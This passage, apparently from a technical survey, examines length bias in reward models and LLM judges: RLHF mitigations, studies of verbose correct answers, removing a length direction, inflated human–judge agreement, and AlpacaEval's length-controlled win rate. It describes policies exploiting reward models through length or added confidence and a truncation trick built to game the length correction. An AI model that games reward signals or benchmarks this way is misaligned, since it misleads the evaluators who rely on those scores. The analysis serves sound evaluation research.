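- **A higher KL penalty.** The team raised $\lambda$ from 0.04 to 0.12.
- **A length penalty.** They added $(1 - \mathrm{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is roughly the starting model's average length and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of rewards. An answer twice as long as $N$ loses one full $\sigma$.
- **Omitting long answers.** They replaced answers more than 24 tokens over $N$ with others from the same batch, so that training never reinforced them.

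Other interventions changed the preference data. To balance it, the team grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. If the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300. For data augmentation, they added 25% more pairs, each ranking an answer that had lost its original comparison above a good answer to a different question. These pairs train the reward model to favour answers that fit the question.

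The table shows the average answer length and the win rate against standard PPO, judged by the same panel of simulated annotators as before. A dash marks a run with no reported result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
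| Higher KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Omitting long answers | 127 tokens, 48% | – | – |
| Balanced data | – | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Augmented data | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

No fix worked on all three datasets. The length penalty and the omission of long answers each failed on two of them, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that training depended heavily on length. But on WebGPT, the policy trained with augmented data wrote answers 40% (91 tokens) shorter than those of standard PPO and did about equally well with the panel.

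The win rates below 50% do not prove that a fix made the answers worse, since the panel may have marked down shorter answers for their length.

When the Stack data was balanced, the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting model's and 109 fewer than standard PPO's, yet the panel preferred them to standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons. A bias towards length would have worked against this policy, so the Stack labels evidently contained useful information about quality, which the reward model learned better when length no longer helped it.

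Balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, yet the policy improved. The test pairs presumably still favoured longer answers, as the original data did, so a reward model that had stopped using length lost an easy way to predict the preferred answer.

On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy was then only 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the labels. Singhal and colleagues take this to mean that the bias is harder to remove there. The reward model may instead have learned to score highly something that makes answers longer, such as specific suggestions, in which case part of the remaining correlation would be legitimate.

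Correcting for length by changing the training data can still make a reward model less accurate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tests a method of giving some training pairs more weight than others and compares it with weighting by length alone. Weighting by length alone reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 9.4 points, while the paper's method reduced it by 1.5 points. The length-only weights were not tuned as a length correction, so gentler ones might have reduced accuracy less.

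Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which they had padded the rejected answer. This brought the reward models' choices on length only 3.4 points closer to people's, but accuracy on the original RewardBench stayed about the same.

### Newer reward models and long correct answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more recent reward models still favour length. It used school maths problems, where a solution can be longer without being more correct. A language model supplied a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same final answer. These longer versions averaged 477 words.

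Each reward model had to score a correct solution above the incorrect one. If length made no difference, its accuracy would be the same whether the correct solution was concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
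| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, favoured long answers. When maths solutions were similar in length, it did no better than chance, and it scored well only when the correct solution was also the long one. The four newer models were much better at recognising a correct solution, but less likely to choose it when it was verbose. When the correct solution was verbose, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong one 44% of the time.

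Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated these models' training data to remove the preference for length, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The rewriting may also have made some solutions confusing or introduced mistakes, in which case a good reward model would be right to lower their scores. Marking down padding is also reasonable, as long as it doesn't push a correct solution below a wrong one.

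The newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores on the varied answers in RewardBench 2, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different questions, so they may partly reflect which questions call for long answers.

Correlations among answers to the same question are more comparable to the 2023 measurements. Fein and colleagues had a small model write 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. For the four newer reward models, the average correlation between length and reward ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues had found. But the older DeBERTa model also reached only 0.17, so the different questions and answers probably explain part of the drop.

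### Removing a length direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, or vector, $h$. The team averaged these vectors over the verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, $p$, is the direction in which the vectors typically move when a solution gets longer. They then removed that component from every vector before the model computed the reward:

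$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

A small example with vectors of two numbers instead of thousands shows the effect. Let $p$ be (0.6, 0.8), and let the reward be a vector's first number plus half its second. A concise answer with the vector (2, 1) gets a reward of 2.5. A wordier version, 3 units further along $p$, has the vector (3.8, 3.4) and gets 5.5. After the correction, both vectors become (0.8, −0.6), so both answers get 0.5.

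The correction removes the component along $p$, whether it raises or lowers the reward, so it can treat models with opposite biases. It narrowed the gap between verbose and concise solutions for all five models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the gap shrank from 25.0 points to 6.4. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap shrank only from 7.5 points to 5.5. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because without the preference for length it could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

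General accuracy fell only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% over the five models on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but their threshold of 5 points is generous because it is about as large as the gap between the best and fifth-best models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

They also tested the correction in best-of-n selection, with 64 answers to each question. On maths problems, the average share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole improvement came from DeBERTa. For general instructions, they computed a new length direction from the longest and shortest answers to other instructions. A model judge, adjusted for length, preferred the corrected picks to the original ones for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the corrected picks won only 46.2% of comparisons, even though the correction had brought the correlation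 between its scores and length closer to zero.

An earlier method estimates how reward changes with length across all questions and subtracts that trend. In the same test, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled answers to different questions. But among answers to the same question, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-n and GRPO both compare answers to the same question, so a correction that works only on pooled data may do little for them.

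In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, an overlapping team, argue that removing one bias can also strengthen the effect of another. If a reward model gives higher scores for both length and confidence, a policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may raise it by sounding more certain, as happened in one of their training runs with a length penalty. They prove that no score based only on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish this substitution from a real improvement, because the outcome also depends on the starting model. None of the 30 published studies of such corrections that they reviewed reported enough about the resulting answers to rule out such a substitution.

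## Do human raters and model judges prefer the same things?

Developers usually check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Agreement can be high even when neither the judge nor the people identify the better answer.

Suppose that two answers are equally good but one is longer. A person and a judge each pick the longer one 80% of the time, independently of each other. Both pick it in 64% of cases (0.8²) and both pick the shorter one in 4% (0.2²), so they agree 68% of the time, although neither has measured quality. In general, if the person picks the longer answer with probability $h$ and the judge with probability $m$, the probability that they agree is

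$$hm + (1-h)(1-m)$$

If a human rater and a model judge each independently pick the longer answer 89% of the time, they agree 80% of the time. The 2023 MT-Bench paper reported agreement of just over 80% between GPT-4 and human raters, as Soumik notes. A shared preference for longer answers could produce that much agreement, but real answers also differ in quality, so the figure alone doesn't show whether length was the cause.

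Correcting for chance does not solve the problem. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach by giving random verdicts in the same proportions. The verdicts are normally "first answer" or "second answer". If the order is random, the longer answer comes first half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa for the 80% example is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36. Soumik describes almost the same value, 0.358, as "fair" agreement.

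A more useful test compares how often people and judges pick the longer answer in the same pairs.

### Ordinary answers, 2023 and 2024

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) introduced the panel of simulated annotators that later judged the length-only experiment. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators preferred it 64%. When only one answer had a list, people chose that answer 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators chose it 63%. *AlpacaFarm* counted this match as a success, because the goal was for models trained on simulated feedback to behave like models trained on human feedback.

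Human raters and model judges both preferred longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. PPO training lengthened them to 683 characters after 40 steps with human preferences, and to 638 after 20 steps with simulated ones. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model credited the German people in one sentence. The model trained on human preferences wrote a paragraph of history that called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. The one trained on simulated preferences wrote a longer history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The team acknowledged that longer answers won more comparisons, but could not tell whether training had improved the models' knowledge or faithfulness.

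The human raters in this comparison were also not fully independent of the models. The team chose 16 crowd workers who tended to agree with its own members, then dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That worker may have been careless, but removing raters who disagree with a model makes the remaining group agree with it more.

The documentation for AlpacaEval compares additional judges on about 650 instructions, each with four human verdicts. The first column of figures covers only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by more than 30 characters. The second column shows how often each judge agrees with the human majority. A single human rater is compared with the majority of the other three.

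| Rater | Picks the longer answer | Agrees with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 64% | 65.7% |
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 68% | 69.2% |
| An earlier GPT-4 judge, from the Vicuna project | 74% | 65.3% |
| Claude | 66% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79% | 67.5% |
| ChatGPT | 59% | 57.3% |
| A rule that always picks the longest | 100% | 62.2% |

The length-only rule came within 3.5 points of a single person's agreement rate and beat ChatGPT's. Llama-3-70B picked the longer answer much more often than people did, yet it agreed with the majority more often than a single person did. A developer who looked only at agreement would not have noticed the model's stronger preference for length.

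Length explained only part of the agreement between people and judges. The length rule, which always picks the longer answer, matched the human majority about 62% of the time. If the majority and AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge had shared only a preference for length, the formula above gives an agreement of 54%, but they actually agreed 69% of the time. This calculation assumes that length has the same influence in every pair. Length could explain more of the agreement if both followed it more closely when the difference was large. The length rule was also poor at ranking models. Across nine models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.27 with the human one, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge, although nine models are too few for a precise estimate.

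*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) argued that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more strongly than people do. The paper used conversations from an Anthropic dataset in which people tended to choose the longer answer. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they chose the longer answer, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. The paper's measure of verbosity bias, based on the difference between these two rates of agreement, was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5.

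This difference does not show that GPT-4 favours length more than people do. If two answers are equally good and a judge picks the longer one with probability $m$, it will agree with a person who chose the longer answer at rate $m$ and with a person who chose the shorter one at rate $1-m$. The difference is $2m-1$, regardless of how often people choose the longer answer. A second person who picked the longer answer 64% of the time would produce a difference of 0.28, nearly as large as GPT-4's. A fair comparison needs a second human opinion on each pair, but the dataset has only one.

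Saito and colleagues describe an earlier, cruder test by the MT-Bench developers, the "repetitive list attack", which lengthened answers to questions such as "What are examples of fruits that are round?" by repeating list items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the longer list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. The test did not include human raters, and repeated items are easy to spot. In a separate experiment by Saito and colleagues, GPT-4 compared creative-writing answers that all came from one small model, and it almost always preferred the longer one when the lengths differed greatly. GPT-4 could reject obvious repetition and still favour length in fluent text, though Saito and colleagues note that the longer answers may have been better.

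*PARIKSHA* (2024) found that people preferred longer multilingual answers slightly more strongly than model judges did. The model judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two answers differed by 40 to 100 words. Both preferences weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers contained gibberish.

In every comparison except the list test, the longer answers may also have contained more information. The results show that people and the model judges of the time had similar preferences, but not whether they preferred the length itself or the added content.

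### Padded answers

People and models seem to disagree about longer answers when the extra words add nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 questions while changing "nothing else". They then had it shorten each longer answer, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the majority preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, whereas the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with the human verdicts, and length was one of the two features on which they disagreed most.

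People disliked the padding only mildly. The published figures are consistent with a majority preferring the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits, and a unanimous vote in only 14. Majority voting also makes a mild preference look stronger. If each rater had independently picked the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would have picked it about 34% of the time. Still, the standard error on the human figure is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between people and reward models.

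The drop from above 60% in the older comparisons to 34% here suggests that people had been responding to more than word count. But the raters' conditions also differed. AlpacaFarm paid 25 cents per pair and expected each to take about a minute, while Bharadwaj and colleagues required a written justification for every choice, which probably made people read more carefully. Some of the padded answers in the Bharadwaj study were also clumsy, like the one about "muscular fortification". A study that gave the same people both ordinary and padded pairs could separate these explanations.

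Soumik's padded pairs allow a comparison between model judges, but not between models and people. The Gemini models and Llama favoured the longer version. With only 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.14, so the scores for GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude (−0.12) are compatible with no preference, and the lowest Gemini score (+0.24) is borderline. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik correctly scored the verdicts by actual length, so in those pairs a preference for the longer answer was a preference for the original.

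Each truncated pair set a thorough answer against a version that Soumik had cut to about 40% of its length. Claude and GPT-4o chose the complete version at least 96% of the time. They could favor longer answers when the length added content, so a low score on padded pairs need not mean a bias against long text.

The scores also depend on the judge's prompt. Soumik's basic prompt asked for a verdict with reasons. A more elaborate one asked the judge to reason step by step and score several criteria, and Soumik ran it twice, once with the answers in each order. The table shows how the change affected the length score and agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

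| Judge | Length score, basic → elaborate | Agreement with people, basic → elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.14 | 58.0% → 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.36 | 63.5% → 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 → +0.56 | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.28 | 65.0% → 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.32 | 66.0% → 65.5% |

Agreement and length score moved in the same direction for all five judges. If the human raters on MT-Bench also favoured longer answers, some of the added agreement could come from a stronger preference for length. But the changes in length score are noisy, and the elaborate prompt could have raised agreement in other ways, for example by changing how often a judge declared a tie. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose between the two prompts by agreement alone would have picked the one with the higher length score for every judge.

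Formatting affected most of the judges more than length did. Soumik gave them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, Soumik and a volunteer chose markdown 57% of the time, while the judges' rates ranged from 53% (GPT-4o) to 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Two people are a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the upper end of the margin of error for the human rate, about 70%, is still well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models.

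Models that judge spoken answers also seem to favour length. *AudioJudge* (2025) selected pairs of answers that people had rated as ties but in which one answer was at least five tokens longer. Every model it tested preferred the longer one. Other people might also have preferred the longer answers, since the ties reflect only the first raters' opinions. The bias hardly changed the ranking of the systems being judged, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no system benefited more than the others.

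### Shared, exaggerated and judge-only preferences

These results fall into three groups. People and judges may favour a feature about equally often, both may favour it but judges more strongly, or judges may favour a feature that people do not. Results for the same judge can fall into different groups depending on the feature.

| Feature and comparison | People choose it | Models choose it | Likely case |
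|---|---|---|---|
| Longer ordinary answer, *AlpacaFarm* | 62% | 64% | Shared |
| Longer ordinary answer, Llama-3-70B in AlpacaEval | 64% | 79% | Exaggerated |
| Markdown, four of Soumik's five judges | 57% | 73–97% | Exaggerated or judge-only |
| Padded answer, reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues | 34% | 60% | Model-only |
| Flattering answer, judges of Bharadwaj and colleagues | about 50% | 75–85% | Judge-only |

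Human verdicts can reveal when a model judge exaggerates a human preference or has one that people don't share, because the judge picks answers with that feature more often than people do. Developers can then retrain the model or change the prompt until the rates are closer. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for padded answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%.

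The same method cannot detect a bias that people and models share, because it uses human preferences as the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models already matched people closely on lists. Training them to favour lists less raised their disagreement with the human majority from 12.6% to 17.3%. The increase is within the margin of error, but its direction makes sense, because if people like lists, a model that favours them less will agree with people less, even if the preference is a bias.

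### Panels of judges

Using several judges reduces errors that differ between judges, but not errors that they all make. If each of 11 judges independently picks the longer of two equally good answers 64% of the time, the majority picks it 83% of the time, so the panel is more consistent than a single judge but also more biased.

Nor do judges make their other errors independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They estimate that the ten provide about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ gives the same result:

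$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

With this correlation, the effective number of judges can never exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8, however many a developer adds. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

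Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper lists possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading of the instructions and conventions that the human raters never wrote down. The data could not separate these causes, so some of the apparent errors may reflect problems with the labels.

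Questions with known answers avoid that uncertainty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models' answers against a judge model's own answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated models more accurate than itself because it marked some of their correct answers wrong.

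These three studies concern errors in general rather than length bias, but they suggest that it is risky to treat a panel's unanimous verdict as strong evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples. Ordinary human preference labels are not enough to do this for length, because the labelers might share the judges' bias.

### Is a preference for detail a mistake?

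A reader may prefer a longer answer because they want the extra information. Someone who asks about the benefits of exercise, for example, may be glad to learn how long to exercise. In a verdict that Saito and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 preferred one of two blog posts about Hawaii on the grounds that it was more detailed and covered a wider range of experiences. That is a sensible reason to prefer a travel post, but a judge with a length bias might give the same reason to justify its choice.

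A more general argument for accepting the preference is that, without a full definition of a good answer, developers have little to aim for except what people choose. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore argue that a model should favour a feature about as often as people do, rather than never. Saito and colleagues go further and consider it enough for a judge that replaces human annotators to reproduce human choices, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful.

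But raters in a paid comparison may not choose the answer that serves a user best. AlpacaEval's developers suspect that the human preference for length in their data came from how they collected the verdicts rather than from a true human bias. They found that their crowd workers often favoured style, including length and lists, over factual accuracy. A worker with about a minute per pair has little time to check facts and will never have to rely on either answer. If this explanation is right, a model judge that matches the workers perfectly would reproduce preferences that come from hurried reading.

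In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly rejected padded answers, which raters who simply liked longer text should have preferred. This is the best evidence that people's preference for longer answers is legitimate. The evidence for a bias is that training on people's preferences led AlpacaFarm's model to write longer answers that included invented history. Both could be true of the same people, who might notice empty words but not false details.

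A direct test would have the same readers compare four versions of each answer: a short one, a padded one, one with useful extra facts and one with false but plausible details. The last three would be equally long, and fact-checkers would confirm what each version contained. Readers who value information should prefer only the version with useful facts to the short one. Readers who respond to length should prefer all three long versions to the short one, and readers who respond to the appearance of detail should like the false version about as much as the accurate one. Having model judges rate the same answers would show whether they make the same choices as the readers, and for the same reasons.

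Preferences would still not show whether the extra information was worth the time it took to read. A study could test this by giving each reader only one version to use in answering questions or completing a task. If the longer version was worth reading, the people who received it should do better by enough to justify the extra time.

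## AlpacaEval and its correction for length

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing one chatbot, Stanford's Alpaca, and became a public leaderboard with more than 120 models. It uses 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better.

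AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length or style, because the data they analysed showed similar biases in people. The GPT-4 judge picked the longer answer only slightly more often than a person did, which seemed suitable for a benchmark meant to predict human preferences.

The match came from answers written without a leaderboard in mind, so it could not be used to predict how the judge or people would react once developers had made their models' answers much longer, on purpose or through preference training. Dubois and colleagues report that AI systems could heavily exploit the uncontrolled biases, in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. They did not show the leaderboard entries to people, so the comparison with human raters is their judgement.

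"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" measured how far a prompt alone could change the AlpacaEval score. With its ordinary prompt, GPT-4 Turbo gets 50% by definition, since it is also the baseline. It scored 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to "answer with as much detail as possible". The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored with an ordinary prompt.

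Part of the 41-point swing may reflect real differences in quality, because a model told to be brief can leave out things a reader wanted. But a developer who saw only the scores would have thought they came from three models of very different quality.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. The predicted probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

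$$q = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{logistic}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%.

The model term is one model's general advantage over the other. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline and how much that difficulty helps each model.

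The length term takes the difference in length between the two answers, divides it by the standard deviation of such differences for that model, and applies the tanh function, which makes the effect level off. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and three as 0.995. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight that length had in the judge's verdicts on this model.

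Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

An invented example shows what the last step does. Suppose that a model term is −0.5, the length coefficient is 1, there is no instruction term, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's:

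| | Sum of the terms | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the length term | −0.5 + 1 × 0.76 = 0.26 | 57% |
| With the length term set to zero | −0.5 | 38% |

The model appeared to be slightly better than the baseline, but the regression attributes its wins to length and rates it as clearly worse.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, because the length term changes sign when the two models swap places and is zero when their answers are identical.

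The regression cannot separate padding from content. It estimates the length coefficient from whether a model did better on instructions where its answer was relatively long, but the model may have done better there because those answers contained more content. If the judge preferred the long exercise answer for its advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day, the length term includes that advantage along with any credit for "muscular fortification". Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the correction assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

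### Effect on the scores

The table shows how the correction changed each model's win rate, in percent, with each of the three prompts.

| Model | Concise prompt | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
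| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's range of scores across prompts from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. It did much less for the others. The range for the June 2023 GPT-4 fell from 13.8 points to 12.2, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Because these models' answers were shorter than the baseline's, the correction also raised their scores, so their ranges shrank relative to their scores. Averaged over models, the relative variation between prompts fell from about 25% to 10%.

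A prompt could still change the ranking. The June 2023 GPT-4's score fell from 30.2% to 21.6% when it was told to be concise, below Mixtral's score with any of the three prompts. The drop might reflect leftover length bias or a fair penalty for missing content, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the length correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters per answer against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. Before the correction, its win rate was 15.8%, compared with 34.9% for a fine-tuned Mistral model that combined DPO with best-of-16 selection and averaged 2,616 characters. After the correction, GPT-4's win rate was 30.2% and the Mistral model's was 30.0%.

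The models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with developers having exploited the length bias. It is equally consistent with developers never having thought about length, since standard training also lengthened answers in all of Singhal's runs.

### Other corrections, and a way to cheat this one

Users of the benchmark had proposed two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for the instructions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for those where it was shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues compared them on rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, relative variation between the three prompts, and the number of points a cheater could gain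 by cutting answers short.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between prompts | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

To game the correction, this test cuts nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and keeps only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting model loses only when its answer is very short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well with longer answers. A plain version of the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

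Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes results to the model term first and to length only afterwards. The score of the entry designed to game the benchmark fell to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw score, and the scores of ordinary entries hardly changed.

### Validation against human votes

The main evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues tested this improvement with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, and found a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

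A larger problem is that Chatbot Arena's voters may favour length themselves, which would make agreement with their ranking a poor test of whether a benchmark has removed length bias. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and concede that its voters may attend to surface features more than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

A second invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that models differ in quality $Q$ and in typical answer length $L$, that the two are unrelated, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores each model at $Q + 0.6L$ and the voters at $Q + 0.2L$, so the voters have a third of the judge's bias. The correlation between the two scores is

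$$\frac{1 + 0.6 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{(1+0.6^2)(1+0.2^2)}} \approx 0.94$$

Removing length from the judge's score entirely leaves $Q$, and the correlation with the voters rises to $1/\sqrt{1+0.2^2}$, or 0.98. This correlation and the one before the correction happen to match the published figures. But removing only two-thirds of the length effect would raise the correlation to 1, because the judge's score would then have exactly the voters' bias. A developer who tuned the correction to best match Chatbot Arena would therefore remove only two-thirds of the effect and leave the bias that the judge shares with the voters.

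Other weights, including a voter bias of zero combined with some random disagreement, could produce the same correlations. Still, the judge on this leaderboard probably favoured length more than the voters did. If their preferences had been equally strong, removing length from the judge's score should have lowered the correlation, but it rose. On the designers' earlier data, the two preferences had looked nearly equal.

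The correction also does not remove the judge's other preferences. Mistral Large had a win rate of 28.2% against GPT-4 Turbo when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged its own answers. Dubois and colleagues used three judges, which all ranked the five models in this test in the same order. They suggest adding terms to the regression for other known biases, such as a preference for lists.

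### Models whose answers are always long

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval estimates how a model would do at the baseline's length without checking whether the model wrote any answers near that length. The estimate requires at least some such answers, a condition statisticians call positivity. If a model always writes much more than the baseline, its results can't show how good its shorter answers would be.

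Suppose instead that, in the first invented example, the length feature is about 0.76 on every instruction and the win rate is 57%. A model term of −0.5 with a length coefficient of 1 fits these results, and so does a model term of 0.26 with a length coefficient of 0. The length-controlled win rate is 38% in the first case and 57% in the second. The penalty that protects against truncated answers favours the second fit, so a consistently verbose model may keep much of the win rate it gained through length. The tanh makes the two fits harder to tell apart because it gives nearly the same value to all answers far longer than the baseline's.

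D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected a real case among their own models, all trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared AlpacaEval with MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. One model had learned to imitate a stronger model's answers, and another had learned from GPT-4 Turbo's small corrections to the model's own answers. The table shows the changes from the original model. For MixEval-Hard, it uses the best result from each training run on two sets of questions.

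| | Imitating a stronger model | Learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | +1,883 characters | +520 characters |
| Length-controlled win rate | +7.0 points | +5.1 points |
| MixEval-Hard, June 2024 questions | +2.5 points | +7.7 points |
| MixEval-Hard, August 2024 questions | +5.1 points | +6.0 points |

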